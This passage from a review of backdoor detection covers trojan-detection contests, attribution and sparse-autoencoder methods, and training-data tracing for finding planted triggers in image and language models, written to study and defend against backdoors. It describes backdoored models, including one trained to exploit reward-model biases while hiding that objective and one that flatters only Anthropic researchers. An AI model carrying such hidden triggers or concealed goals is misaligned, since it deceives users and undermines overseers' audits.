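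A search can start from any image, so it can find triggers that a saliency map of a clean image misses. The neuron ReLU(t₁ + … + t₉ − 8), for example, responds to nine white pixels. Its gradient on a typical clean image is zero, so the map is blank and a search that starts there makes no progress. But if all nine pixels start at 0.95, they sum to 8.55, the neuron is active, and each step makes the pixels brighter until all nine are white. With random pixel values, only about one start in 363,000 would activate the neuron. Real networks tend to respond more gradually, which makes the search easier.

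A pattern found by search is also easy to check by pasting it onto clean images, although one that works is not necessarily the planted trigger.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

The first Trojan Detection Challenge was part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The organizers made the trojans hard to detect by starting from clean networks and penalizing changes that would set the trojaned ones apart. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that differed from the real trigger. Seventy teams submitted results. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report these scores:

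| Task | Best entry | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network have a trojan? (AUC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Which class is the target? (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the trigger, and what is its shape? (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Final round, with trojans from a contestant's method (AUC) | 1.00 | 0.603 |

A team from the company Exness won the detection task with a basic regression model trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights. Another team, IUB, reached an AUC of 1.00 in the final round with a classifier that took the weights directly as input. HRI won the two tasks on the target class and the trigger's position, using trigger inversion as part of its approach. Mazeika and colleagues describe the entries as searches for triggers, classifiers of weights or combinations of the two, and mention no attribution method.

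For comparison, the histogram method of Pilipenko and colleagues, which does use attribution, had AUCs of 0.84 for blended triggers and 0.57 for patches on networks from this contest. The detection task used equal numbers of both trigger types, so the winners must have detected both almost perfectly.

The low score for the trigger's position is more relevant to the search for unknown behavior. Two rectangles of equal size with an overlap score of 28.4% share only about 44% of their area. The task was easier than describing a trigger, since entrants knew that every network had a trojan and that every trigger was a rectangular patch, and they did not have to recover its colors. Weight statistics can reveal that a network has a trojan without revealing anything about its trigger.

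This task was arguably the best opportunity for attribution in any of the contests. The answer was a region of the image, and NeuronInspect's maps could have supplied a candidate by showing which areas stay highlighted across many clean images. No one appears to have published results from trying this.

### The language-model edition

In 2023 the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two language models. Each trigger was text that made the model produce one of 100 malicious outputs, such as a harmful computer command, and each output had ten triggers. Entrants received all 100 outputs but the triggers for only 20 of them.

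Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe the contest as entrants in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their team placed first for the smaller model and second for the larger one, using a search algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The algorithm uses the gradient to estimate which changes to a text would make the desired output more likely, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Other leading teams used similar searches.

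The searches produced the malicious outputs but did not find the planted triggers. The team's official scores for eliciting the outputs were 97% and 98%. A separate score measured how closely the texts resembled the planted triggers. No team scored above 17% on this measure, and random text would score about 14% to 16% through chance matches.

The team found a likely reason by starting its search from triggers it already knew. For the smaller model, the search stayed at the planted trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to a different text that produced the output more reliably. An entrant who picks the text with the strongest effect would therefore often discard the planted trigger even after finding it.

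Attribution on the 200 published triggers would not have solved this. It could have shown which words in them had the most influence, but the other 800 triggers were different texts. The entrants also knew exactly which outputs to look for and could compare the model with its original version, advantages that a defender would normally lack. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that detecting that someone has tampered with a model is much easier than recovering the triggers, but the 2023 contest did not test this.

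### Naming triggers at SaTML 2024

The contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, was the only one of the four to judge explanations by what people could learn from them. It used the twelve trojans from the 2023 study with human subjects. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the official contest page, each entry contained ten images or texts per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Entrants had to beat the earlier record of 49% correct. The organizers offered a separate prize for identifying four secret triggers "by any means necessary".

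In their report on the results, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, feature four entries. None of them is a heatmap:

- RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to produce patches that move pictures into the target class. It also looks for differences between the predictions of the trojaned network and those of a clean one.
- FEUD finds a patch by gradient search, has one model describe it in words and has an image generator redraw it more clearly.
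- TextCAVs returns a list of words for concepts to which the target class is unusually sensitive.
- Prototype Generation builds whole images that represent the target class, with a term in its objective that encourages variety.

RFLA-Gen2 set the new record. FEUD came second, and Reese and colleagues published its score for each trojan. With FEUD's output, participants answered 45% of questions correctly on average, which is below the old record. They were right 59% of the time for patches and 63% for natural objects, but only 12.5% for the four style triggers, the rate expected from guessing. Scores varied widely between trojans, with 92% of participants recognizing the clownfish but only 3% recognizing the apple, whose generated description was of a blue and green object in someone's hands.

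Moore and Shriver, who published the code for FEUD, ask users to supply five "salient" images of the target class. FEUD's search avoids patches that resemble these images so that it doesn't rediscover the class's normal features. The word "salient" can mislead here, because FEUD does not use the images to compute a saliency map of the trojaned network.

TextCAVs comes closest to attribution because it uses a gradient to explain an output. It translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the network's internal activations h, then computes

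v · ∂f/∂h

which is the rate at which the class's score would rise if the activations moved in that direction. An input gradient map asks the same kind of question about each pixel. TextCAVs asks it about named concepts, so its answer can be a trigger that no available picture contains. The method also runs on a clean ImageNet classifier and keeps the words to which only the trojaned network is sensitive. The words come from a language model, so it can't name a concept that is missing from the list.

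The search for the secret triggers was a harder and more realistic test, because there were no options to choose from. Five entries submitted guesses:

| Secret trigger | Network's output | Attack success rate | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

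RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs identified all four triggers, while FEUD and Prototype Generation identified three each. SNAFUE, one of the better tools in the earlier study, identified only the spoon. The least reliable trigger, the chair, was easier to find than the most reliable one, the potted plant. This could be chance with only four triggers, but it is another reason not to assume that a reliable trigger is easy to identify.

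These are some of the best results for people identifying a trigger they did not know, but the entrants knew that the network had been tampered with and that the four triggers were natural objects. Each of their methods also examines one target class at a time, and an auditor might have to go through all 1,000. TextCAVs had a perfect score on the secret triggers but came third in the survey, so a method may give its developers enough information to guess correctly without being as clear to other people.

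### Few entries or many failures

Attribution methods almost never appear among the winning entries, which could mean that they failed or that hardly anyone tried them. The published reports mainly describe successful entries and do not count how many teams used each method.

The 2022 challenge shows how much this matters. Between them, six teams took the top three places in the four tasks on detecting and analyzing trojans. If four of the 70 teams had used attribution and the choice of method made no difference to success, the chance that none of those six had used it would be about 69%. If 35 teams had used attribution, the chance would be only about 1%.

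The entrants' choices are still some evidence, since teams that wanted to win had reason to use the methods they thought would work best. But they may also have followed the existing literature, which had more code for trigger inversion. The rules also affected their choices, since TrojAI excluded human inspection and the SaTML survey favored images and words that ordinary people could understand without knowing what a heatmap is.

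Even if a few attribution-based entries had failed, that would not have shown that attribution cannot detect trojans, because detectors of the same broad type can perform very differently. In the final round of 2022, three well-known detectors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. One of them, MNTD, was a classifier trained on other networks. IUB's classifier was of the same broad type but ranked the networks without error.

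A direct test would take little work, because the 2022 organizers released 500 trojaned networks with the position and shape of each trigger. Anyone could compute attribution maps for clean images on these networks, turn them into predicted regions and measure their overlap with the actual triggers. The result could then be compared with the 6.6% overlap of the best existing method and the winner's 28.4%.

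## Finding triggers in language models through tokens and internal features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so attribution methods for text score tokens instead of pixels. This suits a trigger such as the rare string "cf", which takes up one or two tokens and looks out of place. But the trigger may also be a topic, or a condition such as the date, which may have no fixed place in the text. How much attribution helps also depends on whether the auditor has a text containing the trigger, knows only the hidden behavior, or has neither.

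### Scores for tokens

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't become slightly more like another word. Gradient methods get around this by working on the token's embedding, the list of numbers eₖ that represents token k inside the model. This gives one derivative for every number in the list, and the user has to reduce them to a single score. Two common choices are

‖∂f/∂eₖ‖ and eₖ · ∂f/∂eₖ

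where the first is the length of the gradient and the second multiplies the gradient by the embedding. They can disagree completely. If the embedding is (1, 2) and the gradient is (2, −1), the length is 2.24 and the product is 0, so the same token looks either important or irrelevant. Occlusion works on text by deleting a token or covering it with a mask placeholder.

When the trigger is a single word, the scores can be easy to interpret. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a trojaned text model. The highest score falls on "brilliant" in a clean sentence, but moves to the trigger "entirely" when that word is inserted. "Entirely" is an ordinary word, but it expresses no opinion, so a reader would have reason to wonder why it affects the prediction most.

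Triggers based on topics are harder to find. Suppose a trojan responds to any mention of fruit, and a text contains "apple", "orchard" and "pears". If any one of these is enough, masking them one at a time gives all three a score of zero, as with redundant pixels. Even a correct map shows only words, and the user must work out the condition behind them. If "2028" is highlighted, the trigger might be that number, that year or any future date. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on the trigger word "cf", but when the trigger was the length of the text, the higher scores fell around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the trojan.

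### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

If a trigger dominates the output, a defender can try removing whatever scores highest. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, describe a run-time defense for text classifiers, AttDef, that does this in three steps:

1. A separate language model, ELECTRA, checks whether any token looks out of place. If none does, the text goes to the classifier unchanged.
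2. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scores the remaining texts. AttDef treats every token above a threshold as a possible trigger.
3. AttDef replaces these tokens with a mask placeholder and classifies the text again.

The threshold is the lowest one that lowers accuracy on clean validation texts by at most 2%. A defender who also has the poisoned training data can run the first two steps on it, list the words that keep scoring high for the same label, and mask those words too.

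Li and colleagues tested AttDef on BERT, a widely used language model, trained as a classifier on four datasets. The triggers were inserted words of low, medium or high frequency, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." With the training data available, the averages were:

| Dataset | Trigger tokens found | Share of flagged tokens that were triggers | Fall in attack success | Accuracy lost on clean texts |
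|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 33% | 19% | 64.6 points | 2.1 points |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 77% | 32% | 71.1 points | 1.2 points |
| AG News | 85% | 9% | 98.4 points | 3.4 points |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 65% | 4% | 85.8 points | 4.8 points |
| All four | 65% | 16% | 80.0 points | 2.9 points |

The first two columns of figures describe the list compiled from the training data. When triggers make up 16% of the list, it contains about five harmless tokens for every trigger. For medium-frequency words on IMDB, the list contained no triggers, yet attack success still fell by 91 points, presumably because AttDef also masks the high-scoring tokens in each incoming text. A large fall in attack success is therefore weak evidence that a defender could identify the trigger from the list.

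Without the training data, AttDef reduced attack success by only 48.3 points on average. ONION, which uses no attribution and instead deletes words whose removal makes the text more natural according to another language model, GPT-2, reduced it by about 44.4 points. Each defense did much better than the other in some tests. On the offensive posts, ONION reduced attack success by 63.5 points and AttDef by about 24. On short film reviews with the sentence trigger, AttDef reduced it by 22.6 points and ONION by 3.8, probably because deleting words from a fluent sentence doesn't make the text more natural.

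ELECTRA plays a similar role to the outlier detector in MISA. On the short reviews, attack success fell by 56.7 points without ELECTRA and 50.7 with it, but clean accuracy fell by 7.4 points without it and only 1.8 with it. Attribution alone flags too many harmless words, and ELECTRA screens out most clean texts before that step.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine the gradient with attention, the weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the others. Their defense, X-GRAAD, adds up the attention that token k receives, averaged over all layers, to get Aₖ. It also takes the length Gₖ of the token's gradient. Since each token distributes a total of 1, the average of Aₖ over the text is always 1, and the score simplifies to

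(Aₖ − 1) · Gₖ / (average of G)

X-GRAAD gives a score of 8 to a token with three times the average attention and four times the average gradient, and a score of zero to any token with average attention, however large its gradient. It flags a text whose highest score exceeds a threshold, then misspells the suspect token by inserting or replacing one or two characters.

On BERT, X-GRAAD reduced attack success to 0.0% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. These zeros are odd because the same models misclassify 7% to 9% of clean short reviews, and some of those errors should fall in the target class even without the trigger. The measure may leave out texts that the model gets wrong anyway. The worst result was on ALBERT, a smaller model, where an attack that learns which words to substitute still succeeded 20.1% of the time. Clean accuracy in that case was 81.5%, compared with 92.4%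 with ONION.

Misspelling a trigger such as "cf" disables it because the model has learned that exact string, but a trojan that responds to fruit would still work if "apple" were misspelled. Das and colleagues explicitly assume that triggers are short, rare words. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption for models that fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Its method, UNMASK, scores each token by how much masking it changes the output, and gives more weight to tokens that have little connection with the words around them. A trigger that is the subject of the text would get little of this extra weight.

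### Explaining an alert from another detector

Attribution can also explain an alarm raised by another method. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) tests this on trojaned models that process images and text together. Extra code in these models adds a fixed vector to one layer whenever the text contains the trigger.

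The detector measures how similar each layer's activations are to the next layer's. It learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that deviate from it. The researchers then attributed the detector's anomaly score, rather than the model's answer, to the input's words or tokens. As a check, they removed the top-ranked word or token and reran the detector.

| | BLIP, image search | Qwen3-VL, questions about images |
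|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A word with a Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" | "image" or "images" |
| Triggered inputs flagged | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 |
| Clean inputs flagged | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger ranked first | 1,410 of 1,500 (94.0%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) |
| Alert gone after removal | 1,318 of 1,500 (87.8%) | 491 of 500 (98.2%) |

The BLIP percentages include the 114 triggered inputs that the detector missed, which had no alert to clear. Removal cleared 1,318 of the 1,386 alerts, or 95%, which is a stronger result than the 87.8% calculated over all triggered inputs.

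These are some of the best results for attribution on any trojan, and the removal test confirms that the top-ranked word caused the alert. However, the task was favorable because each trigger was a single word or token and the detector suited a trojan that acts at one layer. Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers. The figures also cover only triggered inputs. On a false alarm, attribution would still rank some word first, and removing that word might also clear the alert.

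### From tokens to internal features

Topics and conditions need a unit of explanation that stays the same when the wording changes. Researchers often use the features of a sparse autoencoder, as TrojAI's evaluation team did. This small network learns to rewrite the activation vector x of one layer as

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ·dⱼ

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction that represents feature j, and hⱼ ≥ 0 is how active the feature is. The training penalizes the use of many features at once, so nearly all the hⱼ are zero for any given token. Researchers then label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most. A feature labeled "fruit" may respond to apples in one text and to an orchard in another.

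Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out an advantage over saliency maps. The same features apply to every token and every prompt, so one can average their scores over many texts and reduce the noise from particular wordings. Their formula for the attribution of feature j to a given response is

δⱼ = −(g·dⱼ) · ((a − ā)·dⱼ)

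Here a is the model's activation on the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the response is likely. The formula approximates how much less likely the response would become if the feature were set to its average level. The approximation is poor where the output has leveled off, as with saturated pixels.

Unlike the gradient alone, this attribution depends on how far a feature's activation is from its average. Suppose strengthening either of two features would make a hidden response more likely at the same rate, with g·dⱼ = −2. The gradient ranks them equally, but if one is 3 above its average and the other is at its average, their attributions are 6 and 0. This matters for finding unknown triggers because, when the trigger is absent, the feature that represents it will usually be inactive and get an attribution near zero. The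 gradient can still show what would happen if that feature became active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that gradients are best for finding features that could cause a response, and attribution for finding those that did.

### Features that score high without controlling the trojan

*LLM Forensics* examines features in the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon language models, whose triggers were already known. Their developers planted two harmless trojans during training, each triggered by a three-word Latin phrase. One phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

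The study selected features by comparing their activity on 5,000 English prompts with the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of training data without the trigger. The translation requests help rule out a feature for "French", which would respond to them as well as to the trigger. For each feature, the researchers computed an F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and none of the other texts.

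They then tested whether the features control the language switch. In the ablation test, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. They counted this test only if the model still switched at least half the time after the autoencoder rewrote its activations, because imperfect rewriting can disable a trojan by itself. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction on clean prompts and checked whether the model switched without the trigger. Each test used 100 prompts.

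The researchers trained autoencoders at three sites in a middle layer of the larger model: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step that follows it, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The best results at each site were:

| Trojan and site | F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
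| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain features that detect the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have a substantial effect on the behavior. This may be because the residual stream accumulates the signal from earlier layers, so removing one layer's contribution leaves the rest in place. The German trojan is easy to suppress but nearly impossible to induce. The researchers attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data.

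They also computed gradient attributions, a cheaper method than intervening on each feature. They defined M as the total score of a set of French tokens minus that of six common English words, both for the next token, and gave each feature the score

hⱼ · ∂M/∂hⱼ

The study calls a feature a "driver" if its score was among the 20 largest in absolute value on at least half of 50 triggered prompts. Across all layers of both models, 105 of the 130 candidate features qualified.

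This label can mislead, as the last layer of the larger model shows. Its three candidate features were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%, when it should have fallen if the features caused the French output. The researchers conclude that the output language is already determined by this layer, and the features reflect it.

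The definition of M probably contributed to the problem, because any feature that makes French words more likely gets a high score, whatever caused the model to write French. Computing the same attributions on ordinary French texts would help separate the effect of the language from that of the trojan, as the translation requests did for the F1 scores. M also concerns only the next token, while the intervention tests classified the language of up to 64 new tokens, so the three features could affect the first French word without determining the language of the whole continuation.

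The researchers also trained autoencoders on data from which they had removed the trigger, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows it. Some features still distinguished triggered prompts, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with some residual-stream features switched clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93%. But the researchers used triggered prompts to calculate the F1 scores, and a real auditor would have to choose features without knowing the trigger.

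*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trojan's signal and found that it passes through the middle layers in a form separate from the model's normal representation of languages. An auditor who knew that the behavior involved French and searched those layers for "French" would therefore miss the signal.

### Working backwards from a known behavior

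An auditor may be able to guess what a model might do wrong without knowing when it would do it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to find the trigger from the behavior alone. They limited the task to triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, as opposed to arbitrary strings, and planted three simple trojans in versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Trojan | Trigger | Fixed response | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
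|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Snow and fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | A sentence on how snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic language together | A warning against pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, starts from harmless prompts and the known response. It computes the gradient of the loss on that response at one layer, averages it over the tokens and prompts, and compares the result with the direction of each sparse-autoencoder feature. The top features are those that would most increase the likelihood of the response if strengthened. Despite its name, this is a gradient method in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's terms.

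A more expensive method searches for a combination of features that produces the response when added to the model's activations. It minimizes

loss on the response + λ·Σⱼ|vⱼ|

where vⱼ is the amount of feature j to add, and the second term favors combinations of few features.

Both methods found the fruit trigger. The top two features from SAE-Attribution were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

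SAE-Attribution needed two rounds to find both topics of the two-condition trojan. On prompts about neither topic, its top ten features were about snow or unrelated subjects. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, fruit features appeared. The second round resembles the earlier example of a star that works only on a wallet. If f = s·w, where s is the star and w is the wallet, the gradient for w is 0 when s = 0 and 1 when s = 1. Supplying one condition can therefore reveal the other. The optimized combination found both topics in a single round.

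One researcher planted the astrology trojan, and another, who knew only the response, looked for the trigger. The optimized features included "astrological signs" and "divine guidance", along with irrelevant ones such as "medical or genetic conditions". The second researcher identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these subjects and observing which of them produced the response. This was a real success, though the word "pseudoscience" in the response was a strong hint. SAE-Attribution also ranked similar features in its top five, but the researchers checked this only after they knew the trigger.

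The methods failed when the behavior was less artificial. The researchers trained another model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They started from a warning against bananas and hoped to find features for peanuts. SAE-Attribution instead returned features for food safety, gluten, and thunder and lightning. The optimized vectors made the model warn about peanut allergies, but none of their top features concerned peanuts.

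They also tried to find the concept of Mars in an unmodified model, starting from the response "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. SAE-Attribution found a related feature in only one of three layers. The feature ranked eighth, after features for killing, punishment and the Bible, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have been unlikely to pick it out. Optimized vectors again produced the response without leading to the concept. As in the 2023 language-model contest, a search can find something that causes the output without finding the cause an auditor is looking for.

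Qin and colleagues could not tell whether realistic behaviors are inherently harder or their methods were too weak. They note that a fixed response may be a bad target if the model would phrase its answer differently. They also had not checked whether strengthening a Mars feature would make the model name those moons. If it would not, no method that ranks features by their effect on the response should have ranked that feature first.

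An auditor who can collect examples of the behavior may get more from attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of responses, each with one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt. For each feature, they subtracted its attribution to the acceptable response from its attribution to the misaligned one, which reduces the effect of what the two responses share. They repeated this with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately.

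In both cases, the 100 features with the largest attribution differences included more that changed the behavior under steering than the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The same feature, which the researchers call "provocative", came first both times. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either list. Attribution can therefore improve the choice of features to test, but this procedure needs prompts on which the model misbehaves only some of the time. Such prompts are rare for a reliable trojan, which stays inactive without the trigger and nearly always acts with it.

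### Audits of planted objectives

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior has no suspicious response to run attribution on. But some hidden objectives also affect ordinary conversations, and if someone notices something odd in one, attribution might explain it.

The best example comes from the model that four human teams audited in 2025. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this objective with attribution graphs. These graphs link input tokens, internal features and the output by how much each contributes to the next. The features come from a network that approximates the model's own computation and is related to the sparse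 autoencoder.

One feature represented the biases as the training documents described them. It was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Other features related to the biases behaved similarly. The graphs connected these features to several odd habits, and the researchers tested the connections by suppressing the features:

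| Habit | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The graph for another habit, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, showed that most of the effect bypassed these features. The developers had trained this habit directly, and the model had apparently learned to associate any recipe with chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Attribution therefore revealed two routes to the same behavior, which the answers alone would not have shown.

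However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective and chose conversations that displayed it. An auditor who noticed the strange verses could have computed the same graph, but would also have had to recognize what the bias features meant. The training data for the features included the documents on the biases, which probably made the features easier to interpret.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when they made it write the user's side of the conversation or continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. They listed the 20 sparse-autoencoder features most active at the start of its replies. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending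 a film or writing unnecessary decimals. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology. The researchers found the feature by its activity, without using an attribution method, and are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor.

*AuditBench* tested this more directly, with an AI agent that knew neither the behavior nor when it occurred. Its sparse-autoencoder tool listed the most active features on 50 general prompts, again without attribution. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool helped little overall, with one clear exception, a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the tool, which had listed features for AI governance and criticism of governments. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times.

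One behavior in *AuditBench* closely resembles a trojan with a semantic trigger. The model gives only positive feedback if the user is a researcher at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped the agent find this behavior. General prompts don't mention Anthropic researchers, so the relevant features may never have become active. Having the model write the user's messages did help. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this method, the agent reached the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

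## Tracing a triggered output to training examples

Heatmaps and internal features explain an output by what happens when the model processes one input. Investigators use training-data attribution to look instead for the training examples that gave the model the behavior. If a trojan was planted by data poisoning, these should include the poisoned examples, and an investigator who found a few might recognize the trigger from what they have in common.

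Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, define the ideal score of a set S of training examples, for a test input called the query, as

(loss on the query after training without S) − (loss on the query after training on everything)

Measuring the effect of each set of training examples removed requires a new training run, so practical methods estimate it. Scoring examples one at a time would also be misleading. If the network learned the trigger from 50 images, removing one leaves 49, and the loss hardly changes. Occlusion fails on redundant pixels for the same reason.

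Normally nobody can check such estimates, because nobody knows which of a network's 50,000 training photographs led it to recognize a deer. When researchers plant a trojan, however, they know which examples they poisoned, so they can count how many of those examples a method retrieves.

### How TracIn works

TracIn, a widely used estimator, comes from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It adds up how much the loss on the query fell each time the network trained on a given example. Suppose that at step t the network has the parameters wₜ and trains on the example z with step size η. Gradient descent changes the parameters by

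wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = −η·∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a small step, the loss on the query q then falls by about

η · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also reduces the loss on q. In a test on handwritten digits, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

Take a simple model whose score for the target class is a weighted sum of three features: trigger, cat and dog. The query is a dog with the trigger, and its loss is low when the model chooses the target class. If every error has size 1, the query's gradient is (−1, 0, −1), and three training examples compare with it as follows:

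| Training example | Gradient for trigger, cat, dog | Product with the query's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with the trigger, labeled as the target class | (−1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean dog, labeled "dog" | (0, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Clean cat, labeled "cat" | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The poisoned cat supports the output, the clean dog counts against it and the clean cat has no effect.

Repeating this calculation for every training step would mean replaying the whole training process. The practical version uses k saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

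TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, q)

where wᵢ is the i-th checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice.

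The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink as the network learns. Once the network has learned a poisoned cat image almost perfectly, the image's gradient is close to zero, while a difficult clean image can still have a large gradient and rank higher. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training approximated the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did.

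### Retrieving poisoned images

Tailor and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 50 images from each of the ten classes. Each class had its own trigger, a 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels in the corner, which moved the image to the next class in the list (cats became deer, for example). Given a triggered test image, each method had to find the 50 poisoned images of the same original class. The table shows the share of them among its top 50 results:

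| Method | Poisoned images found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK (compares compressed gradients) | 0.9% |
| TracIn, last checkpoint only | 1.0% |
| Influence functions (estimate the effect of removing an example) | 5.8% |
| Representation similarity | 98.5% |
| InfoLoss | 100.0% |

InfoLoss, Tailor and colleagues' own method, approximates the network with a simpler statistical model and looks for the set of examples whose removal would leave that model most uncertain about the query. Representation similarity, which only compares activations in the next-to-last layer, did almost as well.

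The test was probably easier than it sounds. Choosing at random from all 50,000 images would find about 0.1% of the poisoned ones, not 1.1%, so the methods probably searched only about 5,000 images of one class, as in the paper's previous experiment. If those images were the ones labeled "deer", the 50 poisoned images were the only cats among them, and a method could find them without detecting the trigger.

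The poor result for TracIn applies only to the last checkpoint, where its gradients are least informative. The scores also understate how useful a ranking could be to a person, who may need to see only one poisoned image to notice the pattern in the corner. Influence functions found few of the 50 poisoned images but often ranked one near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.50 (1 would mean a poisoned image always came first).

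### Retrieving poisoned text

TracIn did much better when Li, Zhao and colleagues tested it on a language model in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. The trigger was a note about a "calibration protocol", and it worked only if the prompt also began with "Review Set". Of the 5,000 examples, 500 combined the two and had a wrong answer. Another 500, like the cover images used for source-specific trojans, had the note in a different context and kept their correct answers. The trojan worked on 80.9% of triggered questions.

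In every example, the response consisted of an explanation followed by a letter. Poisoning changed only the letter. The researchers therefore tried different measures of the model's output on the query. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where random choice gets about 0.10 and a perfect ranking gets 1:

| What TracIn tracks on the query | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 |
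| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 |
| Lead of the answer letter over the next-best letter | 0.782 |
| Logit of the answer letter | 0.872 |

If a response has 50 tokens, the answer letter contributes only 2% of the average loss, so the explanation can mask the letter's signal. But when Li and colleagues instead planted mismatched explanations with correct answers, the explanation loss worked better than the letter loss for some estimators. An investigator therefore has to know which part of the output is wrong to choose the measure.

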